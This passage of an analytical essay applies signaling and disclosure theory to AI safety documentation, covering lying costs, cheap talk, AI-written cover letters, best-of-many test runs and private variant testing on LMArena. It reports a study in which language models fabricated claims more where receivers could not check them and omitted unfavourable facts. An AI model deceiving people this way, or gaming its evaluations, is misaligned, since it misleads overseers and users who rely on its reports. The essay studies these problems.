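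The cost of a lie must also keep growing with its size. If faking a score of 100 cost no more than faking a score of 1, no minimum score would keep unsafe developers out. Editing a number in a document takes the same effort whatever the new number is, so the cost of producing a forgery probably doesn't grow with the size of the lie. The expected penalty can grow with it, if larger lies are more likely to come to light or bring heavier sanctions.

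Gullible receivers can have the same effect as a lying cost. Kartik and colleagues consider a financial analyst who cares about the average response of many investors, a fraction of whom believe every word. The analyst exaggerates by b divided by that fraction, so each gullible investor is misled more when there are fewer of them. With b = 0.5 and one investor in ten gullible, the exaggeration is 5. A larger exaggeration would push the average response beyond what the analyst wants. Sophisticated investors subtract 5 and learn the truth, while the gullible ones lose money.

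### When only the sender knows what an honest report would be

In these models the receiver knows how costly each claim is for each type. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) drops this assumption. Each sender has a private anchor, which is the report it would make if it didn't want to influence anyone. For a financial analyst this may be the output of a proprietary valuation model, and for an auditor an internal risk score. The sender incurs a cost for moving its report away from the anchor, and the receiver sees only the report.

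Two senders who know the same facts may therefore report different numbers. Bertomeu finds that when reports have no upper or lower limit, they can become more informative as it gets easier to move away from the anchor. Senders then exaggerate more, which spreads their reports over a wider range, and the random differences between anchors become small relative to the differences between reports of good and bad news.

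His closed-form example shows the size of the effect. Let the truth be normally distributed with variance 1, let the anchor be the truth plus noise of the same variance, and let the sender want the receiver's action to be 0.5 too high. Moving a report by x costs half the cost parameter times x². His formulas then give:

| Cost parameter | Receiver's remaining uncertainty | Average exaggeration | Sender's average loss |
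|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 50 | 12.4 |

When forging costs nothing, the anchor no longer matters and reports become cheap talk. The outcome as the cost approaches zero is therefore completely different from the outcome at zero. The bounded model with a large bias has no such jump, because information has already disappeared by the time k reaches zero.

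If nobody communicated, the sender in this example would lose only 0.625 on average. At the two lower costs, the sender would prefer no communication, but it can't achieve that alone because the receiver would read a modest report as bad news. Bertomeu shows that when the truth is bounded, the sender's expected spending on exaggeration approaches a finite limit as the cost parameter falls. If bad news can be arbitrarily bad and the conflict of interest persists there, the spending grows without limit.

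The result rests on strong assumptions. The receiver's response must change continuously with the report, as when an investor decides how much to invest, which excludes yes-or-no approvals. For near-full revelation, Bertomeu also assumes that a sender with better news gains more from raising the receiver's action, and that the receiver's response to a noise-free version of the reports approaches the fully informed response as forging costs vanish. This last condition selects the equilibria in which communication works well, so the theorem shows that information can survive, but not that it must. A weaker result requires fewer assumptions. In his smooth equilibria, if the anchor tends to rise with the truth, the receiver is better off than with no information by at least a fixed amount, at any positive forging cost. If reports have a highest and lowest value, extreme senders still pool at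 those values.

### What cheap talk can still convey

Crawford and Sobel showed that at k = 0, a sender whose interests are close enough to the receiver's can still report a range that contains the truth. In the example with types between 0 and 1, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. With b = 0.1, the best equilibrium has two ranges, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. A sender at 0.3 most prefers a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Senders below 0.3 prefer the lower response, and those above prefer the higher one. When b is 0.25 or more, no such division exists, and cheap talk conveys no information.

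An equilibrium in which the receiver ignores everything also exists for every b. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard result that, under a regularity condition, there is one equilibrium for each number of ranges up to a maximum. The maximum falls as the bias grows, and both sides do better on average with more ranges. They may still not reach the best equilibrium, because each one is stable once both sides expect it.

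Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, propose choosing an equilibrium in which the lowest type does not prefer to reveal itself, a condition they call "no incentive to separate". In the example with b = 0.1, the lowest type's ideal action is 0.1. If the receiver ignores all messages, the action is 0.5, and the lowest type would rather reveal itself and get 0. In the equilibrium with two ranges, it gets 0.15, which it prefers to 0, so only this equilibrium passes. Under the same regularity condition, the test always selects the equilibrium with the most ranges.

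One justification for the test is that lying usually takes at least a little effort. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik 2003) studies senders who make a formal report, which takes some effort to falsify, and add a remark, which takes none. As in the earlier examples, they want a higher action than the receiver would choose. When falsifying is very easy, there are equilibria in which every sender submits the highest possible report and only the remarks carry information. The receiver may therefore still be learning something when all the formal reports are identical. The lowest type could still reveal itself by submitting a lower report, so the equilibrium must leave it at least as well off as it would be if recognised. *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games* (Kartik and Sobel 2010) typically reaches the same selection by successively eliminating strategies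 that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

Very small lying costs can therefore help people coordinate on the best available use of cheap talk, but they don't create the common interests that the approval game lacks.

When interests are close enough, a receiver may do better still by letting the sender decide. With b = 0.1, a sender who decides always chooses an action 0.1 too high, which gives a squared error of 0.01, while the best cheap talk gives an average squared error of about 0.03. In this example, the economist Wouter Dessein showed that delegation beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys anything. Kartik finds that lying costs reverse this. When k is at least 0.25, asking for reports is better than delegating at any bias. He proves this for biases below 3/16 and finds it numerically for larger ones. In this model, a lower cost of lying strengthens the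 case for self-regulation by senders with a small bias, because their reports become less useful.

### Evidence that is only weakly verified

Barton studies senders who want nearly the same thing whatever the truth is, much like the developers in the approval game. Earlier theorists had found that costless messages can sometimes inform the receiver even when the sender's preferences don't depend on the truth at all. In one of Barton's examples, a broker who earns a fee on a client's trading volume can credibly indicate whether the client should hold more or less of an asset, because either recommendation produces trades.

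Such communication depends on the broker being exactly indifferent between messages. Barton proves that it typically breaks down if brokers have slight private preferences, because these would determine the message regardless of the truth. It can still work if the truth also slightly affects the broker's preferences in the right way.

His model of "weakly verified disclosure" provides such an effect. The sender presents pieces of evidence, each ruling out one possible state of the world, and can fabricate any of them with little risk because checks rarely catch a lie. Genuine evidence is still slightly less risky than fabricated evidence, which gives senders in different situations slightly different reasons to choose each message. Barton shows that this is enough to stabilise every equilibrium in which the links between states and the messages sent from them form a connected pattern without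 loops. A uniform dislike of lying is enough only when a single message is ever a lie or when senders lie in only one state.

The approval game behaves similarly. When k is zero, the regulator refuses every record and unsafe developers don't care whether they forge, so any forging rate from 25% to 100% is possible. If k is even slightly above zero, the rate returns to 25%, and a record raises the regulator's belief that the developer is safe from 0.5 to 0.8. But the regulator approves records with probability k, so it approves almost none when forging is almost free.

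More concern for the receiver doesn't always help either. In another of Barton's examples, a salesperson advises a customer who can buy a cheap product, an expensive one or nothing. Honest advice sometimes depends on the salesperson sending a message that may lead the customer to buy the expensive product when neither product is suitable. A salesperson who cares slightly about the customer would instead steer them to the cheap product, which does less harm. In this example, that removes every equilibrium in which advice has any influence.

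### Language models as senders and receivers

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how language models behave in settings between cheap talk and hard evidence. In its game, one model knows the values of 12 or 24 attributes of a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which values to state and adds a short written justification. A second model estimates all the attributes. Half of the attributes are checkable, and the second model can check some of the claims about those, at a cost and with tools that are sometimes noisy.

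The sender pays a small cost for each claim and gains when the receiver estimates certain attributes to be high. If a perfectly reliable check contradicts any of its claims, it loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. Five models played every combination of roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing. The results for the game with 12 attributes were as follows, where the distortion scores weight each false claim by its size and importance:

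| Model | Distortion of checkable attributes | Distortion of uncheckable attributes | Payoff as sender | Payoff as receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 | −0.20 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

Most of the models that lied did so more where the receiver could not check. Lying about checkable facts brought little benefit. GPT-5-mini earned as much as Grok with a fifth of the distortion, and GPT-4.1-mini earned nearly as much without making any false claims. In the game with 24 attributes, Kimi kept falsifying checkable attributes at the same rate. Receivers caught it more often there, and Grok overtook it as the best sender.

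Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are good at persuading tend to be bad at resisting persuasion, though GPT-5-mini did well at both. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates were about as accurate as the others', but it did badly as a receiver, mainly because its checking costs were more than twice those of any other model.

To isolate the effect of verifiability, the researchers replayed the game under two other sets of rules, with Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver. When they removed the claim costs and all the checks, Grok lied much more about both kinds of attribute. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of every attribute Grok disclosed, Grok almost stopped fabricating and instead left out unfavourable attributes. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic verification and least accurate with no checks. As verification weakened, the receiver also became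 more suspicious of true claims. Honest claims lose credibility in the same way in the approval game.

This comparison involves only one pair of models. The version without checks also made claims free, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes. The prompts included instructions for senders to maximise their payoff and an explanation of the penalty for getting caught. The results therefore show how these models respond to incentives, but provide little evidence of how honest they would be without such instructions.

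The receiver's checking habits were also easy to improve. The researchers gave Grok, which played the receiver, a summary of which claims the most successful receivers had checked and how much they had spent. In the game with 24 attributes, its checking costs fell by 18.7% and its payoff rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

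## Signals that worked only because they took effort

Someone who forges a test record risks exposure and punishment because the record is false, but a cover letter that software wrote in seconds may be entirely true. The letter misleads an employer only if the employer takes it as a sign that the applicant read the job description and thought about the work. For such a letter, the expected penalty dF in the forging cost k = c + dF is roughly zero. Nearly all the deterrence therefore comes from the production cost c, which technology lowers.

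### How effort tells types apart

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how education can signal ability even if it teaches nothing useful. Able workers find studying easier, so they may be willing to earn a degree when weaker workers are not. Employers can rely on the degree without checking what anyone learned, as long as they know that earning it would have taken a weaker worker more effort than it was worth.

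The approval game can work the same way. Suppose that the regulator can't judge the content of a safety document and looks only at its length. Each page takes a safe developer 0.01 units of effort, because it has well-organised tests and notes to draw on, and takes an unsafe developer 0.02. If the regulator approves only documents of at least 50 pages, an unsafe developer would need 1 unit of effort, which is all that approval is worth, so it has no reason to try. A safe developer needs only 0.5 units and is approved.

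The required length is 1 divided by the unsafe developer's cost per page. The safe developer's spending therefore depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost per page, safe developer | Cost per page, unsafe developer | Pages required | Safe developer spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 500 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.00125 | 800 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 |

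In this model, cutting the effort of writing to a tenth for everyone does no lasting harm, because the regulator can ask for ten times as many pages. The harm comes from narrowing the gap between the effort a safe developer needs to write each page and the effort an unsafe one needs. When both need the same effort, any length that deters an unsafe developer also deters a safe one.

In practice the level of costs matters too. If the regulator kept its 50-page standard after costs fell tenfold, an unsafe developer could meet it at a cost of 0.1. The regulator may be unable to raise the standard far enough to compensate, because nobody wants to read 500 pages.

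Evidence that someone can check can be convincing without this difference in effort. A genuine test record may take a safe developer no effort to produce and still convince the regulator, as long as the regulator can rerun the test or penalise a false result. Such a record is no weaker when writing becomes easier. But checking every sentence of a long document can't restore what readers used to infer from its length, because the sentences may all be true even if the document took little effort to write.

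### What happened to cover letters

Freelancer.com is a large online marketplace where employers post short jobs, and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared applications before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

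The researchers had a language model score each proposal on nine criteria, with double weight for the five that concerned how well the worker had tailored it to the job. Proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got no credit for tailoring. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and submitting the application, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

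In that period, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them more, even when the researchers compared applications by the same worker. Effort also predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. A proposal that scored one standard deviation higher for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $25.67. General writing quality and relevant experience, which a worker can describe once and paste into every proposal, had no clear value to employers.

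By the last months of the data, from late March 2024, the value of a one-standard-deviation improvement had fallen to $14.85. The platform had introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and proposals written with it scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. They were also longer, at 155 words instead of 89. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took more time tended to score lower.

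Proposal scores varied more than before, but they no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted this, but employers could no longer infer that effort from the text.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how losing the signal would affect hiring by modeling the market before ChatGPT and simulating it without signaling. In the simulation, workers in the top fifth by ability were hired 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have higher costs, so they did worse when employers chose mainly on price. Reputation and other visible characteristics were little help to employers because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

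These hiring figures come from a simulation, not from observed changes. The researchers inferred workers' ability from their effort and prices, and the simulation removes the signal entirely, although in reality it had lost a little under half of its value. Total welfare changes little in the simulation. Workers lose 4% of their surplus, while employers gain slightly because lower wages make up for weaker hires.

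Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the platform's writing tool. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, and employers couldn't see who had done so. The data cover 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs over eight months in 2023. The researchers measured tailoring by how closely the important words in a letter matched those in the job post.

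The researchers first compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters improved most, which narrowed the differences between workers and so weakened the letter as a Spence signal. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private conversation with the employer) by about 5%, but this result did not hold up in robustness tests.

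After the platform launched its letter-writing tool, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% across the market, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Workers used the tool for only 17% of letters. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for those letters and by 36% for letters written without the tool. Some workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT, but those who still wrote their own letters also lost credibility.

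The change appeared within a month and was larger among employers who had recently hired on the platform. This part of the study compares the market before and after the launch, with no unaffected group for comparison, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only a month before the launch. The fall therefore can't be attributed to one tool with much confidence, though there is little doubt about the general cause.

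Employers turned to workers' records instead. The link between callbacks and the platform's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall rates of interviews, hiring or completed jobs, or in wages. Hiring could still have shifted from more able to less able workers, as it did in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where the overall hiring rate also barely moved. The simulation's 5% fall in wages is harder to reconcile with these findings, but Cui and colleagues' data cover only about five months after the launch, and wages may take longer to adjust.

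A reputation score can make up for an uninformative letter only if the applicant has a history. The shift to reputation scores therefore favours established workers over newcomers. Scores would be less useful in a market such as college admissions, where most applicants have no comparable record.

### When some senders are better at gaming

In Spence's model, a worker's cost of signaling depends only on the quality that employers care about. Frankel and Kartik's *Muddled Information* (2019) adds a second difference between senders. Each sender has a natural action, which it would take if nobody were drawing conclusions from its behavior, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily it can go beyond that action. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) gives the example of web search, where a site's natural action is its real relevance to a query and its gaming ability is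 its skill or willingness to optimise for the search engine.

A high action may come from a good sender or from one who is skilled at gaming the signal. Frankel and Kartik find that as the stakes rise, or as manipulation gets easier, actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about how the sender would act without an incentive to game the signal.

A simple version shows how quickly this can happen. Let a developer's care determine how long its safety document would naturally be. Care and gaming ability are unrelated, and each is normally distributed with variance 1. For each extra unit of length, a reader raises its estimate of the developer's care by w. The developer pads the document by s × w × its gaming ability, where s is the stakes relative to the cost of padding. The best weight for the reader is the share of the variation in length that comes from care:

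w = 1 ÷ (1 + s²w²)

At s = 2, w is 0.5, so length still resolves half of the reader's uncertainty about care. That share falls to a fifth at s = 10 and a tenth at s = 30. The reader can subtract the average padding, as in the lying-cost models, but can't tell how much a particular developer added.

The stakes also rise when more people rely on the same document. Frankel and Kartik show that when more observers can see an action, the existing observers may learn less from it. A document that helped engineers when they were its only readers might therefore become less useful to them once investors and regulators start to reward it.

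A reader who can commit to a policy in advance does better by giving manipulable data less weight than seems justified afterwards. At s = 2, reducing the weight w from 0.5 to about 0.42 lowers the reader's average squared error from 0.50 to 0.46, because developers pad less in response. The reader is then tempted to raise the weight again, since the documents have become more reliable.

As of 2023, writing tools had not reduced this problem on Freelancer.com, though in principle they could by making everyone equally good at gaming. Of the workers who had access to the tool and tried it, about a quarter used it for more than 90% of their applications and nearly half for fewer than 10%. A polished letter could therefore reflect how often a worker used the tool as much as their interest in the job.

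### How types can still separate, at a price

Two theoretical papers from 2026 find that a signal can keep working despite AI and still leave people worse off. In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own, and employers can't tell the difference. Doing the work signals ability and builds skill, but buying the output builds no skill.

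In the equilibrium Cetemen and Ozdenoren focus on, employers still learn every worker's ability. Wherever workers buy AI output, each extra unit they submit raises their pay by exactly its price. Buying one more unit gains a worker nothing, so workers of different ability are willing to submit different amounts. This separation is delicate, and in other equilibria some buyers of different ability submit the same amount, so employers can't tell them apart. Cetemen and Ozdenoren defend their choice of equilibrium by showing that it survives small changes to the model.

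The most able workers buy no AI output, but they have to outdo what others can buy. Unless AI output is very cheap, they work harder than they did before it existed. Many of the workers who buy it work less, some even less than they would if employers could observe ability and effort directly. If the submitted work has no value in itself, as with most student essays, no worker gains from the technology and most lose. As the price of AI output approaches zero, workers submit ever more output and put in almost no effort of their own.

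Watermarking seems an obvious remedy. The model assumes that it works perfectly, so employers can always identify human work, and that they pay only for that work. If workers can't sell AI output elsewhere, the market for it closes. Workers then return to the old rat race, putting in more effort than they would if employers knew their ability, and any useful output AI would have produced is lost. Whether people end up better off depends largely on how much that output would have been worth.

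Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, holds ability fixed and studies the companies that sell the assistance. Separation can again survive at a higher cost because, as in the table of page costs, a strong sender has to produce more to stand out when imitation gets easier. In one numerical example, a provider improves its tool for both strong and weak senders, and the output required to prove ability rises by 17%. Welfare falls even though the receiver learns everyone's ability both before and after the improvement. The provider profits because strong senders need to buy more assistance.

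His model also shows how separation can break down while honest work is still cheaper overall. Suppose again that a page costs safe developers 0.01 and unsafe developers 0.02, and that a subscription costing 0.18 reduces these costs to 0.004 and 0.005. An unsafe developer then saves 0.015 a page, so it subscribes for any document longer than 12 pages. A safe developer saves only 0.006 a page, so it subscribes only for documents longer than 30 pages.

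Between 12 and 30 pages, each extra page costs the safe developer twice as much as it costs the unsafe developer. The safe developer's total cost advantage shrinks from 0.12 to 0.03 over this range and doesn't return to 0.12 until the document reaches 120 pages. A document of that length would cost the safe developer 0.54 more than a 12-page one.

Now suppose the reader is a customer who pays in proportion to the probability that a model is safe, and that half of all models are safe. Proving safety would raise the payment from 0.5 to 1, but the extra cost would exceed that gain. Vaccari's conditions for pooling hold, so safe and unsafe developers both submit 12 pages and the customer learns nothing. A 20-page document wouldn't help the safe developer, because an unsafe one could add the extra pages at a lower cost.

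Vaccari contrasts written work with a "hard signal", such as a supervised work trial, in which AI can't easily replace the sender's own ability. Hard signals give strong senders a larger advantage in effort over weak ones, so strong senders can stand out with the least effort by using hard signals as much as the receiver can accommodate and written work only for the rest. If the receiver can supervise enough trials, written work is unnecessary.

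A smaller expansion of verification, however, can leave the receiver with less information. Supervised trials reduce how much assistance strong senders need to buy, and a monopoly provider may respond by redesigning its product and prices for weak senders. The market can then move from separation to pooling. This outcome requires a provider that can set prices. When several providers offer the same existing tool, Vaccari finds an equilibrium in which they sell it at cost and the signals fully reveal ability.

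### What length can show about safety documents

The evidence from Freelancer.com concerns letters of about a hundred words, so it applies to long safety documents only by analogy. The finding that transfers best is that readers also gave less weight to letters written without the tool. Similarly, a developer whose staff spent weeks writing a thorough system card may get little more credit than one that generated a similar text in an afternoon. If readers then rely more on reputation, new developers will find it harder to earn trust than established ones.

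Reputation may also be a weaker substitute here. A freelancer gets a rating after every job, but serious safety failures may be rare and may come to light long after a model's release, so a good record so far could reflect either care or luck.

The effort of writing probably never deterred a large AI developer, though. Effort distinguishes careful senders from careless ones only if the time it would take a careless sender is worth about as much as that sender hopes to gain. A minute or two of writing could be enough on Freelancer.com because each application was worth so little. Before ChatGPT, a job attracted 29 applications on average and the winning price averaged $113, so an average application brought in less than $4. Even several months of staff time would be negligible next to the revenue from a major AI model.

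If length did show care, the more likely reason is that developers had to run many tests before they could describe them in detail. That link is weaker now that software can produce a detailed account of tests that nobody ran. But such an account is a false statement, unlike a generated cover letter, and its author faces the expected penalty dF. A regulator can ask for the underlying logs or signed records, have someone repeat a test, or question the staff who ran it. Questioning staff is the closest of these to a supervised work trial, since people who did the work should find unexpected questions about it much easier to answer.

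Safety documents can also improve when writing becomes easier to produce. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing meant to persuade, which loses its value as a signal when it takes little effort, from writing meant to inform, which gets better. A system card serves both purposes. An engineer who wants to know how a model handles a particular task benefits from a fuller description of the tests, whether a person or an AI wrote it, provided the results are genuine.

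## Selective reporting: misleading with genuine results

A developer can mislead readers without forging anything by running a safety test ten times and publishing only the best result. Anyone who checks will find that the run took place and produced the published score, but readers who think it was the only run will overrate the model. In selective reporting like this, a sender shows genuine results because they are favourable, and the receiver doesn't know how many others there were.

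Unraveling doesn't prevent this, since a receiver can hold missing results against a sender only if it has some idea that they exist.

### How much the best of several runs exaggerates

Suppose a model's true score on a test is 50 and scores vary randomly between runs, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten runs is below 57.5 only if all ten are. Each run has about a 93.3% chance of scoring below 57.5, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 0.5. The best of ten runs is therefore above 57.5 about half the time, and its average is 57.7.

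| Number of runs | Average of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 |
| 5 | 55.8 |
| 10 | 57.7 |
| 27 | 60.0 |
| 100 | 62.5 |

The developer would prefer a low score on a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon. On average, the lowest score in ten runs is 42.3.

A reader who knows there were ten runs can subtract 7.7 from the best score. The corrected figure is fairly accurate, with a standard deviation of 2.9, compared with 5 for a single run and 1.6 for the average of all ten.

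A reader who doesn't know how many times each developer ran a test can correct the scores only on average. Suppose half of developers run the test once, the other half run it ten times, and the reader knows nothing else about their models. The best correction is to subtract 3.8 from every score. If all the models have a true score of 50, the reader will on average rate those tested once at 46.2 and those tested ten times at 53.8. This gives developers who ran the test once a reason to run it more often.

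Real tests show the same effect on a smaller scale. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each AI agent set-up ten times, unchanged, on 500 programming tasks. The gap between the best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One set-up averaged 23.9% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, for which the formula gives an expected best run of about 26.1%, and the actual best was 26.4%. Choosing a lucky run could therefore produce the improvements of two or three points that developers often announce.

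### What a pass is worth when the regulator expects selection

So far, the developer in the approval game has known whether its model is safe. Here the developer must test the model to find out, and nobody can forge the result. In 2011 Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied this problem, known as Bayesian persuasion, and worked out which test a sender would choose if it could commit to publishing the result. In this game, the developer's best test passes every safe model and a quarter of unsafe ones. A pass raises the regulator's belief that the model is safe from 0.5 to the 0.8 needed for approval, so the developer wins approval 62.5% of the time.

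If the developer can secretly repeat this test and show one pass, a pass means less:

| Runs available | Unsafe models with at least one pass | Regulator's belief after seeing a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 76% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 94% | 0.51 |

If developers can run a test two or more times and report only a pass, a regulator who understands this refuses everyone. A developer can restore its credibility by choosing a stricter test. If an unsafe model has only a 2.8% chance of passing each run, its chance of passing at least once in ten runs is back to 25%.

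Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that this can work even if the regulator doesn't know how many runs the developer could make. Suppose every developer can run the test once, and after each run has a 50% chance of having the time and money for another. In their worked example, adapted to the approval game, the developer uses a test that an unsafe model passes one time in seven. The developer repeats the test as often as it can and shows a pass if it gets one. An unsafe model then gets a pass a quarter of the time, so the regulator's belief after seeing one is again 0.8. The developer does as well as if it had committed to publishing everything.

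In their model, the sender loses nothing by withholding if two conditions hold. First, the sender must always be able to run at least one test. Second, when evidence is unexpected, the receiver must have a justifiable response that leaves the sender no better off, whatever the truth, than any outcome under full commitment. Refusing approval meets the second condition here because the developer wants approval whether or not its model is safe.

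The first condition is more fragile. Arieli and Stewart also consider senders who may be unable to run a test. They prove that a sender whose preferences don't depend on the truth can still do as well as with commitment only if, in every state of the world, its worst outcome is at least as likely as having no test. In the approval game, the developer's best policy never leads the regulator to refuse a safe model. Even a small chance of having no test therefore breaks the result, because the regulator has to refuse silent developers, and some of their models are safe.

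### When a better result is still possible

Unlike approval, some decisions have several levels of success, so a good result can tempt people to look for a better one. In an example from Lou's *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023), a professor wants a raise from a dean who initially gives his research a 20% chance of being good. The dean will give a small raise, worth 1 to the professor, if that chance reaches 40%, and a big one, worth 1.2, if it reaches 80%. The professor must show his evidence in the order he gathered it, but he can hide the most recent results.

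If the dean could see all his tests, the professor would choose one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times out of eight. A pass would raise the dean's belief that the research is good to 40%, and the professor would get the small raise half the time. But if he tests in private, he can follow a pass with a second, conclusive test and report it only if the research passes. The dean then has to assume that a professor who shows only the first pass failed the second test, so the first pass earns him nothing.

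The professor's solution is a test that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. A pass raises the dean's belief that the research is good to 80% and earns the professor the big raise, so the professor has no reason to continue testing. Lou puts the chance of a pass at 40%, but the test's probabilities imply 25%. The professor's average payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and the dean gets more accurate evidence than if all the tests had been public.

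Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study how the effect of selective reporting depends on what the receiver knows. Their sender runs one public test and can then run up to a certain number of private ones. If the receiver knows that number, the sender does as well as it would with commitment, because it can disclose the full number of results, running uninformative tests if necessary, and so prove that it is hiding none. If the receiver is very unsure of the number and the sender could gain by adding a selected result to its best public test, the sender always does worse than it would with commitment.

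Arieli and Stewart's main theorem is more favourable to senders in such cases because it lets the receiver dismiss unexpected proof, even when it is conclusive. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to believe such proof, which seems more realistic. The two approaches give the same result in the approval game, where a pass already secures the best outcome.

A sender may also be able to drop the beginning of a record. A new hedge fund often trades privately before it accepts outside investors, who don't know when that trading began. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) finds that in equilibrium a fund's manager may include some early losses that he could have left out. A longer record is harder for a fund that started later to match, so investors don't hold those losses against him.

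### Choosing what to learn

A sender may have no bad results to hide because it chose not to look for them. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) models a sender that privately decides what to investigate and can misreport its findings only within limits. If the sender can prove at least some news that is better than the receiver's prior belief, then in equilibrium the receiver learns everything the sender has learned. The sender can still influence the receiver's decision by choosing what not to learn. The developer does this when it chooses a test that a quarter of unsafe models pass instead of one that all unsafe models fail.

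Escudé finds that the receiver does best when the sender can prove only the best possible news. In the approval game, that news is conclusive evidence of safety. If only such evidence were verifiable, the developer would test thoroughly and report what it found, and the regulator would average 0.5. If partial evidence were verifiable too, the developer would go back to the lenient test and the regulator would average 0. But few real safety tests are conclusive, so a regulator usually can't insist on such evidence.

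### Why publishing the totals may not help

Outsiders can sometimes see how many items passed and failed but can't check whether the right ones passed. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) calls a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by swapping messages between items without changing the totals.

Their main example is a used-car dealer, 30% of whose cars are good. A buyer will pay the fixed price only if a car is at least 50% likely to be good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With full commitment, the dealer would pass all the good cars and three-sevenths of the bad ones. Then 60% of all cars would pass and half of those would be good, so buyers would buy any car that passed. The dealer's average payoff would be 1.2 per car.

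If buyers see only that 60% of cars passed, the dealer can fail every good car and pass bad ones instead. Sales would stay the same, but the dealer would keep the good cars and average 1.5. Buyers foresee this and stop buying. The same problem defeats any other grading scheme. A grade that persuades buyers must go to a better mix of cars than some grade that doesn't. The dealer can then take a good car with the persuasive grade and a bad car with the other, swap their grades, and gain 1 each time. So no grade can give buyers useful information, and the dealer averages 0.3 from keeping the good cars.

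Swapping is harmful here because the dealer most wants to sell the cars that buyers least want. A school that gains more from placing an able student than a weak one would lose by swapping their grades, so employers who can see the overall grade distribution can trust its grades. When the sender's payoff doesn't depend on quality, as in the approval game, the sender gains nothing by swapping, so every policy is credible. A developer whose riskier models earn more once released is in the dealer's position, and publishing its pass rate would not make its individual passes believable.

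### Private testing on the LMArena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses the better one. The site converts these votes into scores using a standard statistical model that accounts for each opponent's strength.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that companies could test many unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on the site's leaderboard for vision, for a total of 43. The researchers acknowledged that several of them worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

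To measure the benefit of testing several variants, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing more variants, but they report it inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 variants in the text and about 100 points for 10 in the summary.

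Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It also objected, in *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that the simulation confused choosing a better model with choosing a lucky score. In Arena's own simulation of identical models, luck added about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. New votes then reduce that gain, since the chosen model keeps competing.

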